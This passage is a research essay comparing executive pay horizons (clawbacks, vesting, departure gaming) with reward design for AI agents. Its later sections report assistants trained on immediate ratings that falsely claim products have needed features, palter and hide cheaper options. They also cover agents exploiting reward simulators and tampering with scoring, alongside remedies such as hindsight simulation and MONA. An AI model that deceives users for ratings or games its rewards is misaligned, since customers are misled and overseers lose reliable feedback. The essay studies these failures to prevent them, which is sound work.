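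Clawbacks could also increase operating cuts by making reported profit more trustworthy. Chan and colleagues cite a 2005 model by Ewert and Wagenhofer, in which tighter accounting rules make share prices respond more strongly to reported profit. Boards may then also tie pay more closely to profit. Each extra dollar of profit, including one gained by canceling research, becomes worth more to the manager. In the simple model without a target, raising the manager's share of profit from 2% to 3% would increase operating cuts by half.

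The evidence for this second route is mixed. Several studies cited by Biddle and colleagues found that CEO pay became more sensitive to profit after firms adopted clawbacks, but one did not. In Chan and colleagues' data, CEOs who received more of their pay as a bonus did less real earnings management, the opposite of what the model suggests.

In its 2015 proposal, the SEC warned of "an increased likelihood of an executive making inefficient operating decisions" once accounting judgments became less useful for reaching a target. The 2020 draft by Biddle and colleagues quotes this warning.

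### An experiment on board monitoring

In an experiment, the researchers decide who faces a clawback, which avoids the main weakness of matching. The American Accounting Association's *How Board Monitoring and Mandated Clawbacks Shape Managers’ Use of Discretion* summarizes an experiment in which 127 experienced MBA students acted as CEOs with a short-term profit goal. They could reach it through accounting choices, such as adjusting warranty estimates, or operating choices, such as cutting advertising.

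A mandatory clawback pushed the students toward operating cuts when board monitoring was weak, but did not change their choices when monitoring was strong. The proposed explanation is that a strong board already limits both accounting manipulation and opportunistic operating cuts, so the clawback has little accounting manipulation left to displace.

This exercise supports the claim that clawbacks can cause substitution, which the company data alone cannot establish. It is weaker evidence of how much substitution to expect, since the students did not risk their careers and may have found a board described on paper easier to fear or ignore than a real one. It also suggests that the order of reforms matters. A board that cannot judge an advertising cut may do better to learn how before it makes accounting maneuvers riskier.

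### Fewer misstatements and pleased investors

Clawbacks also appear to do much of what their supporters want. An earlier study by Chan and colleagues (2012) and one by DeHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013) found fewer misstatements after companies adopted them. Audit fees fell, and share prices responded more strongly to reported profit, which suggests investors trusted the figures more. Iskandar-Datta and Jia (2013) found that share prices rose when companies announced a clawback. The 2020 draft by Biddle and colleagues also lists lower borrowing costs and longer loans among the benefits.

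According to Biddle and colleagues, DeHaan and colleagues found that companies became less likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts after adopting clawbacks. This is direct evidence that executives did not fully replace accounting maneuvers with operating cuts. If they had, they should have kept hitting their targets as often as before.

Denis (2012) doubts that fewer restatements mean better accounts. Executives may be reluctant to disclose an error that would trigger a clawback, and auditors who trust the clawback may put less effort into finding errors. The fall in profit-raising accruals partly answers this objection, because measuring accruals does not depend on anyone admitting a mistake. The rise in share prices is harder to interpret, because investors may have judged correctly that better accounts were worth more than the lost research, or they may not have foreseen the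 cuts.

### What a restatement trigger leaves out

These findings are limited evidence against long horizons in general, because a clawback triggered by a restatement extends the time in which a company can penalize only one kind of act, misreporting. It does not judge the executive on the company's later results. The finance chief who lowers the warranty estimate faces three more years of risk, while the one who cancels research faces none, because the accounts correctly show that the company spent less. Extending the recovery period from three years to ten would still not penalize the research cut.

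By contrast, neither delayed vesting nor the clawback in Hoffmann and colleagues' theory depends on an error in the accounts. Delayed vesting exposes the executive to any later fall in the share price, and the clawback takes effect when the bank fails.

The SEC describes the purpose of Rule 10D-1 as returning money that executives would never have received if the accounts had been right. It did not design the rule to judge later performance. Intelligize's *Companies Going Above and Beyond Clawback Requirements* reports that the consultancy FW Cook examined 45 companies worth more than $10 billion each and found that 80% had chosen policies broader than the rule. Mondaq's *Clawback Enforcement Under SEC Rule 10D-1* lists the usual additions as misconduct, reputational harm, breach of fiduciary duty and violation of restrictive covenants, such as a promise not to join a competitor. A lawful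 decision to cancel a promising project would rarely fall under any of these.

A board could instead reclaim bonuses when later profit disappoints, but it would have to define disappointing. After the research cut, the washing machine company's profit falls from $60 million to $50 million in year two and stays there. A clawback triggered by falling profit would take effect that year, but it would also take effect after an honest one-year windfall. A clawback triggered by losses would never take effect. To identify the harm itself, the board would need a record from year one of the $6 million a year it expected the project to add from year four, and some way to tell whether the project would have delivered it.

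## Gaming near the end of the window and the threat of early dismissal

Even if a board could measure the profit lost to a canceled research project, the executive who canceled it might already have left. Every evaluation window has a last year, when an executive has few or no scores left. A board can also end the window early by dismissing the executive. In both cases, a contract that looks long-term can encourage short-term conduct.

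### Why gaming rises before departure

Suppose a CEO will leave after three years and receives 10% of each year's profit until then. The CEO can cut advertising, which raises this year's profit by $1 but lowers profit by 40 cents in each of the next three years, so the company loses 20 cents overall.

A dollar of gaming in year one earns the CEO 10 cents but costs them 4 cents in each of the next two years, for a net gain of 2 cents. In year two, the net gain rises to 6 cents, because the CEO bears only one 4-cent cost before leaving. In year three, the CEO keeps the full 10 cents. The table shows the net gain, in cents per dollar of gaming, for four ways of paying the CEO.

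| Share of profit in years 1, 2 and 3 | Share after departure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | None | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 10%, 10%, 7% | None | 3.2 | 7.2 | 7 |
| 6%, 8%, 10% | None | −1.2 | 4 | 10 |
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 8⅓% for three years | −1.3 | −0.7 | 0 |

Cutting the last year's share to 7% makes gaming less attractive in that year but more attractive in the first two, because the CEO loses less when the harm arrives. A rising share stops gaming in year one and reduces it in year two, but leaves it unchanged in year three. It also gives the CEO less reason to work hard in the first two years.

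If the CEO received no pay after leaving, the board could eliminate gaming only by setting the last year's share to zero. Gaming in year two would then not reduce the CEO's later pay, so that year's share would have to be zero too, and then year one's, leaving the CEO with no performance pay.

*CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism* (Marinovic and Varas, 2019) studies the same trade-off in a full contract model. The CEO in the model dislikes risk and chooses both how hard to work and how much to manipulate the performance measure, and the harm from manipulation takes time to show. Tying pay to performance on a given date encourages both work and manipulation on that date, but deters manipulation before it. The best contract for the company defers pay and lets incentives vest at an increasing rate. By the CEO's last years, pay is very sensitive to short-term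 results, and manipulation intensifies. The company accepts this manipulation because a contract that ruled it out would also reduce the CEO's effort.

Paying the CEO for results after departure, as in the last row of the table, removes the temptation to manipulate results. But it exposes the CEO to three more years of risk, when there is no more effort for the company to encourage. If the extra pay needed to compensate for risk rises with the square of the CEO's share, as it does in many such models, those three years increase that extra pay by about 69%. Marinovic and Varas find that the company generally tolerates some manipulation even when it could tie the CEO's wealth to its performance forever.

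A contract's incentives can rise toward the end even if the board doesn't expect gaming. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) derives this pattern in a model without manipulation. In that model, pay can't fall below a minimum, which makes strong incentives costly early on. This constraint matters less as the contract nears its end.

### What departing CEOs do

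Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, studied companies in research-heavy industries and found that CEOs spent less on research in their final years in office. According to *Executive Compensation and Horizon Incentives* (2012), a later presentation of these findings, the cuts were smaller where CEOs owned shares. There was no evidence that the cuts were associated with poor performance, or with lower spending on equipment and other investments whose cost companies spread over later years. The pattern therefore fits gaming better than a general cut in investment.

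Later studies disagree about whether CEOs cut research spending before they leave. Gibbons and Murphy, in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, expected such cuts because profit-based bonuses are an important part of CEO pay, but they found that spending on research and advertising tends to be highest in a CEO's final years. Liu and Liu, in their review of other studies in *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee*, report that Murphy and Zimmerman (1993) attributed the cuts to poor performance and that Cazier (2011) found no cuts before retirement. According to Lammertink (2022), in *The CEO career horizon problem*, Cazier suspects that earlier results reflect differences between companies, which could arise if CEOs near retirement tend to run companies that do less research anyway.

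Boards may also anticipate that a CEO near retirement will cut research spending. Liu and Liu cite Cheng (2004), who found that changes in a CEO's option grants followed changes in research spending when the CEO was close to retirement, but not when the board lacked such a reason for concern. If many boards link option grants to research spending in this way, an average across all companies could show no cuts even though CEOs would make them without that incentive.

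Liu and Liu tested this idea on 13,606 annual observations of large American companies from 1998 to 2011. CEOs within two years of retirement were more likely to cut research if they had more power or if the directors had served longer. *CEO retirement and Cost Stickiness* reports a similar pattern for selling and administrative costs. Retiring CEOs cut these costs when sales fell, and they cut more where monitoring was weaker.

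*R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* questions whether this is gaming, because companies publish their research spending and a board could object to a cut. But a board that sees total spending may not know whether the canceled projects were worthwhile, so publication makes gaming harder without ruling it out.

Pensions allow a more specific test because some depend on company performance. Kalyta (2009), also cited by Liu and Liu, found that CEOs with such pensions used accounting adjustments to raise profit in the years before retirement. Share prices fell around these CEOs' retirements, but not around CEO retirements in general. The end effect therefore seems to be a real risk when pay depends on the final years or the board is weak, but there is no good evidence that most departing CEOs game their results.

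The approaching end of a contract can affect how much a CEO invests, even if the CEO hopes to stay. strategy+business' *How CEO Security Affects Investment Strategies* describes a 2011 study by Moqi Xu of 3,717 CEO contracts and summaries of employment terms. Under fixed-term contracts, investment fell by 8% in the second-to-last year and by another 9% in the last, about 16% in total. CEOs whom the company could dismiss at any time invested much less throughout their tenure. Companies in risky industries such as software are more likely to use contracts that allow this, so the difference between the two groups may partly reflect the industry. It still suggests that a CEO who might be dismissed soon behaves somewhat like one who is about to leave.

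### When the board can dismiss the CEO halfway

Long vesting periods, which are meant to make a CEO care about later results, can have the opposite effect when the board judges a new CEO on early results. Laux (2011) shows this with a three-date model in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*.

1. At t0, the board hires a CEO without knowing whether they suit the company, and grants them stock options. The CEO decides whether to put effort into learning the business, and divides a fixed budget between a quick project and a slow one that is worth more.
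2. At t1, the early results arrive. Success proves that the CEO is a good fit. Failure makes this less likely, and the board dismisses the CEO.
3. At t2, the later results arrive, and the options are worth something only if these are good.

If the options vest at t2, a CEO whom the board dismisses at t1 loses all of them, so the CEO needs both early and late success to collect. Suppose a CEO who suits the company has a 30% chance of each if he or she splits the budget evenly. Putting the whole budget into the slow project changes the chances to 10% early and 50% late. The CEO's chance of collecting is then 9% with the even split and 5% with the slow project. The even split is the CEO's best choice however much the slow project is worth to the company, because a larger payoff at t2 raises the value of the options without changing these odds.

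Now suppose that early success is worth $50 million to the company and late success $100 million, that half of new CEOs are a good fit, and that replacing a CEO costs $1 million. Before subtracting the CEO's pay, the company can expect $23.9 million from the even split and $27.8 million from the slow project. The options lead the CEO to neglect the project that would produce long-term results, even though they vest only after those results are known.

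Laux's remedy is to let some options vest at t1 but forbid the CEO to exercise them until t2. A dismissed CEO keeps these options and so loses less from an early failure. Their value still depends on the company's later success, so the CEO has a reason to invest in the slow project even if someone else will finish it. Cash severance pay would also reduce the loss from early failure, but it wouldn't give the CEO this reason to invest. With the numbers above, the CEO would put the whole budget into the slow project if a third of the options vested early.

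However, the remedy weakens the incentive to work. A CEO who makes no effort to learn the business will be dismissed, but will still profit from the options that have already vested if the successor does well. To make effort worthwhile, the board has to increase the whole grant. If the effort costs the CEO $1 million, options with an expected value of $1 million are enough when they all vest late. When a third vest early, the expected value has to be $5 million, so the company would pay $4 million more to gain $3.9 million. It does best by letting about 15% of the options vest early, which leads the CEO to put about 70% of the budget into the slow project. Some short-term investment can therefore remain even under the best contract the board can write.

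Early results also help the board find out whether it hired the right person. Laux compares the board to a university department that wants long-term research but encourages a new professor to do some quicker projects first. Without any short-term work, the board could have little basis for deciding whom to keep.

Long vesting does encourage long-term investment, as in the standard result, if the CEO's job is secure, for example because they have already shown that they are right for it. A CEO who will certainly stay until t2 needs only late success, and the slow project offers a 50% chance of it instead of 30%. Requiring the same minimum vesting period for every executive could therefore help with established CEOs but backfire with new ones.

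Dismissal is common enough to matter. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* classified 39.8% of 2025 CEO departures from Russell 3000 companies as forced. That is a share of departures, so a CEO's risk of dismissal in any one year is much lower. Laux also cites Yermack (2006), who studied 179 CEO departures and found that executives generally lost their unvested shares and options unless they had reached a minimum retirement age.

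Ladika and Sautner found that investment fell after companies sped up the vesting of their CEOs' options. This finding doesn't count against Laux's remedy, because those CEOs could sell their shares soon after the options vested, and Laux would make them wait to sell.

A board could also make dismissal less likely. *Managerial Short-Termism, Turnover Policy, and the Dynamics of Incentives* (Varas, 2018) describes a manager who can finish a project sooner by lowering its quality, which the company cannot fully observe. The company reduces this temptation by deferring pay and dismissing managers less often. By Laux's reasoning, the drawback is that the company may keep some bad managers.

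### Pay that keeps vesting after departure

*Dynamic CEO Compensation*, by Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, proposes a "dynamic incentive account" that removes the end effect by continuing to vest after the CEO leaves. The company puts the CEO's expected pay into this account as company shares and cash. The CEO can withdraw only a set fraction each year. If the share price falls, the account uses some of its cash to buy more shares, so the CEO still has enough at stake to work hard.

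In the simplest version, the CEO works for three years, does not discount the future and cannot game the results. If the company's return in year one is 1% higher, pay rises by a third of a percent in each of the three years. A return that is 1% higher in year two raises pay by half a percent in years two and three, and one in year three raises that year's pay by the full 1%. The total reward for effort is the same every year, but the part paid immediately grows as the end approaches.

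Suppose next that the CEO lives for two years after retiring and can add 0.8% to the return in year three by taking 1% off the return in year four. The reward for year three's return is now spread over years three, four and five, and the gaming raises pay by 0.8% in total. The CEO would keep this gain if pay after retirement did not depend on year four's return, so the account ties pay in years four and five to that return, at 0.4% for each percentage point. The 1% drop then lowers pay by 0.4% in each of those years, or 0.8% in total, which cancels the gain.

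This exposure has to last as long as the harm can stay hidden. If gaming can take up to five years to show, the account cannot fully vest until five years after the CEO leaves. An impatient CEO also needs more exposure after retirement.

The main drawback is again risk. A retired CEO loses money if a recession hits the company, and so has to be paid more in advance. Edmans and colleagues argue that preventing gaming is still worthwhile, because the harm from gaming grows with the size of the company and far exceeds any cost that depends on the CEO's pay. Marinovic and Varas treat preventing gaming as a special case that suits companies where manipulation is very costly or easy to rule out, and they doubt that it can explain why manipulation is so common. The two groups disagree largely about how much harm gaming does compared with the cost of making a retired CEO bear risk, which probably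 varies between companies.

According to *Understanding CEO-Employee compensation dynamics* (2026), CEO pay still tends to depend on fairly short performance horizons. One exception is the severance agreement of Stanley O'Neal, the former head of the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which Edmans and colleagues quote. Under that agreement, his unvested shares continued to vest on their original schedule.

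The account does not solve the problem of early dismissal, because the model assumes the CEO stays for a fixed period. Edmans and colleagues expect that a CEO who leaves early would forfeit part of the account. If that rule also applied to dismissed CEOs, it would recreate the incentive in Laux's model to produce quick results. A board could avoid this by taking money back only from CEOs who resign and letting those it dismisses keep their locked shares, but it would then pay more to some CEOs who performed badly.

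### The same logic for a trained agent

These papers are about executives, so applying their findings to trained agents is an inference. Training ignores anything that happens after the last counted step. If a harm takes three steps to appear, an agent is not penalized for causing it in the last three steps, whether the task has ten steps or a thousand. A longer task makes those steps a smaller share of the task but does not remove them. An agent can learn to behave differently in those steps only if it observes something, such as a step counter, that indicates the end is near. Ending tasks at random would hide the end, but then harm caused at any step might go uncounted.

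The AI equivalent of having executives' pay vest after they leave is to keep measuring outcomes after the agent's last action and include them in its reward. An AI agent doesn't need extra pay for bearing risk, as executives do, so this should be cheaper than delayed vesting. But later events that the agent didn't cause would make the reward noisier, so training would probably need more examples.

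Laux's argument should also apply when an evaluator stops attempts that look poor halfway through and rewards only those that finish well. An attempt then has to pass the halfway check and finish well to earn anything, so training can favor quick results for the same reason that the CEO prefers a 9% chance to a 5% chance. Giving stopped attempts some credit for the final outcome would reduce this pressure, but only if someone continued the work from where the agent left it, and it would also reward some attempts that deserved to fail.

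## Judging AI advice after its outcome is known

A shopping assistant's last action is its final message, so anyone who rates it at the end of the chat judges the advice before seeing its main consequence. Experiments by Liang and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI systems game ratings less when the ratings come later.

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates the customer's decision and its result after each conversation. The evaluator sees this simulated result before rating the advice.

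### How an assistant can distort an immediate rating

A customer who rates advice straight after a chat has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the prediction depends on what the assistant said. Let s stand for the facts about the products, z for the customer's state of mind after the chat, and U(s, z) for the utility the customer gets by acting on z when the facts are s. In simplified form, the two values that Liang and colleagues compare are

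$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\sum_s b(s\mid z)\,U(s,z),\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\sum_s w(s)\,U(s,z)$$

Here b(s | z) is the probability the customer assigns to the facts s after the chat, and w(s) is the probability the simulator assigns to them without having seen the chat. The assistant's words change z. In the foresight value, z affects both what the customer does and how well they expect it to turn out, while in the hindsight value it affects only what the customer does.

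Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. If the assistant admits this, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it claims that the cheapest set has 8K and the customer is 95% sure this is true, the customer expects a utility of 1 with probability 0.95 and −1 with probability 0.05, so the foresight value is 0.9. The hindsight value is −1, however sure the customer was. Training on foresight value therefore rewards the false claim, while training on hindsight value rewards the admission.

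Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an inaccurate simulator, because the assistant cannot change the simulator's errors by what it tells the customer. They also show how much a limited window can miss. If the evaluator sees N periods of consequences, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where r is what the customer experiences in one period. The bound shrinks as N grows because the discount factor γ gives distant periods little weight. If γ is 0.9 a year, consequences after year five can still account for up to 53% of the largest possible difference between two assistants, and those after year 20 for up to 11%. The bound also assumes that the evaluator notices everything that happens inside the window. It doesn't cover harm that occurs in year one and stays hidden, which is a large part of what makes research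 cuts hard to deter.

### The shopping experiment

The experiment used ten product categories. In each scenario, the customer chose among three products, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution and refresh rate. The assistant could see the features, except those listed as "not specified". The customer had a requirement, sometimes saw the prices, and had to ask the assistant about everything else.

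Two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as assistants. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcome. It read conversations from two stores and chose the store that had served the customer better. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, then tested the assistants on 1,200 further scenarios.

With immediate feedback, the customer chose between the stores knowing only the conversations. With partial hindsight, the customer also knew whether the product they had bought met their requirement. With oracle hindsight, the customer knew the full facts. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B trained with two methods, PPO and DPO. In PPO, the assistant keeps producing new answers and a reward model scores them. DPO trains the assistant directly on a fixed set of comparisons. Ratings here run from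 −1 to 1, as does utility.

| Training method and feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, because no other result scores below zero. Customers would on average have done better to buy nothing, yet their ratings were close to the maximum. Hindsight made utility positive, and most of the gain remained when the much weaker assistant model simulated the outcomes. Hindsight also cut the average rating by more than half, so a company that watched only ratings would think the assistant had become worse.

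The pattern was the same when Llama-3-8B recommended restaurants and online courses. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility, and hindsight raised utility.

A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), looked more closely at what immediate ratings had taught the assistants. When its own data showed that the cheapest product lacked the desired feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it in 12% of cases before training and 68% after. When the data did not specify the feature, the figure rose from 21% to 85%. The model had become less likely to report the facts, although it was not much more confused about them.

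After this training, the most harmful tactic was paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. An answer that paltered was associated with a utility loss of 0.89, up from 0.49 before training. An evaluator who checked each sentence for accuracy would miss it. A hindsight rating can penalize paltering even if the rater doesn't notice it, because a misled customer ends up with the wrong product whether the statements were true or false. Delayed vesting has a similar advantage.

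### The study of 200 people

In the main experiment a language model played the customer, so Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online. Half used the version trained on immediate feedback and half the version trained with partial hindsight. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

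| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost the same, so an evaluator who saw only those ratings could not have told which assistant was misleading people. For the assistant trained with hindsight, people who gave higher first ratings also tended to have made better purchases, but the other assistant's first ratings had no significant link to how good the purchases were.

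The study's 200 participants provide less evidence than their number suggests, because there were only ten scenarios and participants chose among answers that the assistants had generated in advance. People in the same scenario were therefore reacting to much the same text. The differences are large and appeared consistently across the scenarios, but ten shopping problems are a narrow basis for estimating how large they would be elsewhere.

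A separate check compared the simulated customer with real people in ten scenarios, with 30 people each. The simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority every time, and its purchases and other actions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in 18 attempts.

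Training on shopping alone also affected how truthful the assistants were on other subjects. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up content, Llama-3-8B's question-answering accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight. Average scores on the hallucination tasks in TrustLLM, a broader test, were 44%, 43% and 50%, respectively. The benefit of hindsight on HaluEval was mostly that it avoided the damage done by immediate feedback, while on TrustLLM the model improved on its starting point. Hindsight training also did better on TruthfulQA, which uses questions that tend to draw false answers.

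### Harms that the outcome does not reveal

Liang and colleagues report a case in which an assistant trained with hindsight still gave bad advice. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 model and a $770 model both had them, but the assistant said that only the $950 model did, so the customer bought that one. Partial hindsight did not expose the error, because it covered only the product the customer had bought, which did have adjustable racks.

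If an AI conceals a cheaper product, an evaluator with partial hindsight will almost never find out, because they see only the product that was bought. A longer window would not help, though it might for a false claim about the purchased product. The evaluator would need to see the other products too, as with oracle hindsight.

This could be a case of substitution, although we can't tell from one example how often it happened. If it was, the customers were still better off. The dishwasher buyer's utility was 770/950, or 0.81, so the concealment lowered it by 0.19, while an unsuitable purchase scores −1. Unlike tactic B in the two-tactic model, the remaining tactic here is much milder than the one it replaced, and average utility rose.

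In the study of 200 people, those who bought nothing received no new information before the second rating. A customer whom the assistant wrongly talks out of a suitable television loses up to 1 in utility, as much as someone who should have bought nothing loses from an unsuitable purchase. But the customer who bought nothing never finds out. Hindsight ratings of this kind therefore penalize bad recommendations more reliably than missed good ones. They could make an assistant too cautious, and average utility does not show whether this happened.

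The experiment also judged each case by one fact about one purchase. A simulator can run through ten years in seconds, but it can show only the harms it models. One that checks only whether a television has 8K resolution will not reveal that the set breaks in year three. To judge the canceled research project, a simulator would have to predict the products the project would have led to. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with several stages will need more elaborate simulations. Rewarding an agent for outcomes may restore the incentive for multi-step gaming that foresight approval is meant to remove.

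The experiment provides good evidence about tactics whose harm is quick to check and easy to trace, but it did not test the slow, hard-to-trace harm of tactic B.

### When training exploits the simulator

The assistant cannot change the simulator's errors, but it may still learn to exploit them. For example, if a simulator wrongly treats every expensive television as reliable, an assistant that steers customers to expensive sets will get good hindsight ratings without distorting anyone's beliefs about the outcome. The assistant had little opportunity to do this in the shopping experiment, because the simulator could look up whether a product met the requirement.

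*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) shows the problem in a harder setting, where a model learns to propose AI research and is rewarded by a second model that predicts how each proposal would turn out. When the predictor stayed fixed, the gap between predicted and real rewards rose sharply after 64 training steps and reached about 2.0 by step 96. When the predictor was periodically corrected against real experiments, the gap stayed below 1 and fell from 0.85 to 0.17 after a fourth correction using 236 real runs. A developer who relies on simulated outcomes would therefore have to keep collecting some real ones, which brings back part of the delay that simulation avoids.

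### Later ratings from real users

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected real hindsight ratings with a browser extension. The extension asks users to rate a chatbot's answer, watches for a related event such as a booking confirmation, and then asks whether they would now rate the answer differently. Eight people used it for two weeks, and 71 of their 182 recorded conversations received a second rating.

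Trust changed between the two ratings, mostly downward, which participants attributed to checking other sources or reviewing their options. The direction fits the shopping experiment, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.045 and participants rated six qualities, so one result at that level could easily be chance. The related event also does not prove that the user acted on the advice.

The study is more useful for showing what collecting hindsight feedback would involve. About 61% of the conversations never got a second rating, and those may have turned out differently from the rest. The extension also has to monitor browsing and email to know when to ask, and many users would refuse that. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings. Doing so over months would create another incentive to change the users themselves.

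Later outcomes don't always reveal harm. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in online retail in which sales rose after the introduction of generative AI. It found no increase in product returns and no fall in customer ratings.

### Training on events that have been settled

Forecasting is the task best suited to real hindsight feedback, because the event eventually shows whether the forecast was good. *Future-as-Label* (2026) contrasts this feedback with judgments from a language model, which works from the same information the forecaster had and may share its biases. The event's outcome is evidence that did not exist when the forecaster answered.

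The usual score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while one who says 95% has an expected score of 0.27. Exaggeration might impress someone who rates the forecast immediately, but it scores worse on average once the result is known.

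In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues used a score of this kind to train a model on more than 2,100 already settled questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model's calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and how often events happened, improved by 30% to 40%. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on events that haven't happened yet. It generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores each prediction, and updates the model once the outcome is known. Three open models made better predictions over successive days of training.

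These results show that training can use real delayed outcomes, so simulation is not always necessary. They are weaker evidence about gaming, because a forecaster usually cannot influence the event and the score measures almost exactly what the developer wants. By contrast, a shopping assistant influences what the customer buys, and an executive influences the profit they are judged on.

### Agents that act over several weeks

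*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that last for weeks. Like *FutureSim* (2026), it replays real events in order, so an agent sees only what was public on the simulated date. Two of its eight tasks let agents learn from settled outcomes. In one, the agent watches eight prediction markets for four weeks and has to warn of sudden price moves before they start. In the other, it spends 30 days picking Reddit posts that will attract at least 50 comments within a day.

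The agents learned without changing their weights, the numbers that training normally adjusts. One method gave the agent a daily record of past decisions and their results. Another ran three copies of the agent and, each day, accepted only the decisions of the copy with the best results so far.

Selecting among copies raised the average score on the Reddit task in all six combinations of model and timing method. For example, one GPT-5.6 model improved from 43.3 to 49.2 out of 100, and one Qwen model from 23.9 to 32.1. The daily record helped in five of the six. Neither method consistently helped with the price warnings. The gains are uncertain because Jin and colleagues ran each combination only three to six times and scores often varied by ten points or more between runs.

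Selection seems to have helped mainly by dropping agents that started with a bad plan. One Qwen agent that checked Reddit every 12 hours scored 5.5, while another that checked every 6 hours scored 38. Agents that set their own waiting times rarely changed them much, even though they could see within hours which posts had become popular. A longer window gives an agent more evidence about its mistakes, but the agent may not act on it.

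The replayed world also does not respond to the agent. Recommending a post cannot make it more popular, as it might on the real site, so the agent has little opportunity to game the outcome. ReLiveGym therefore tests whether agents learn from later results, but not whether they would manipulate those results.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tests agents whose decisions change what happens later. Each agent buys produce for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. In some versions, restaurants that receive incomplete deliveries order less over the following weeks. Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule. In a closer study of nine models, agents connected falling orders to their own missed deliveries in 21% of the relevant runs. They made that connection and then protected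 all their customers within three days in only 4% of the relevant runs.

Practice in the simulator partly helped. Bansal and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue from situations recorded in earlier runs, then tested it on a business it had not seen. The trained model abandoned its protection of customers 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8, and the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by about $1,500, but the standard error was $1,100, so the increase could be due to chance.

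An agent could save money by letting deliveries lapse in the simulation's last weeks, because the resulting lost orders would fall after day 90. The simulator's final score therefore subtracts 30% of the value of the orders the wholesaler is likely to lose over the next 28 days, and writes off stock the wholesaler is unlikely to sell in time. The evaluator can count some later harm without waiting for it because Bansal and colleagues wrote the rule that links missed deliveries to lost orders. If a real customer stayed away for a year, a 28-day deduction would cover only about a thirteenth of the lost orders.

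## Longer training horizons and longer tasks give AI more ways to game

Rewarding an agent for later outcomes, as the wholesaler simulation does, gives it a reason to avoid delayed harm. It also rewards early actions that make later scores easier to earn, including tampering with the scoring. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind train the agent to optimize only one step at a time and have an overseer judge each action by its expected later effects. They call the method MONA, for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

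### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

In each state s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a with the highest expected return:

$$\pi(s_t)=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t,a)+\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\right]$$

MONA drops the sum over later steps and adds the overseer's approval:

$$\pi(s_t)=\arg\max_a\;\left[r^I(s_t,a)+r^A(s_t,a)\right]$$

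Here r^I is the immediate reward from the task and r^A is the foresight approval. The overseer can spend months researching an action or ask the agent to explain it, but must not base approval on what the action led to.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks only whether each test is correct, so easy tests and thorough tests both earn 0.1. The agent's program passes all the easy tests, for a reward of 1, but would pass only 70% of the thorough ones, for 0.7. With γ equal to 1, ordinary training credits the easy tests with 1.1 and the thorough tests with 0.8, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both kinds with 0.1, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer either.

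Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it directly could increase the objective the agent is trained on. At step t, an ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step t to the end of the task. A MONA agent has one over only the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof traces which rewards an action can influence. An action can affect later rewards by changing the states that lead to them, but MONA doesn't count those rewards when evaluating the action.

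MONA still rewards the agent for winning approval, so the agent has a reason to make its present action look better than it is. MONA therefore removes the incentive for multi-step gaming but not for single-step gaming. In a blog post about the method, the DeepMind researchers argue that this is a good tradeoff because a single action is easier to evaluate and gives an agent fewer ways to tamper with its evaluation. Developers can also choose steps small enough to limit the damage. But single-step gaming can still be serious, as when one false claim about a television was enough to sell a customer the wrong set.

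### Easy tests and disguised nationality

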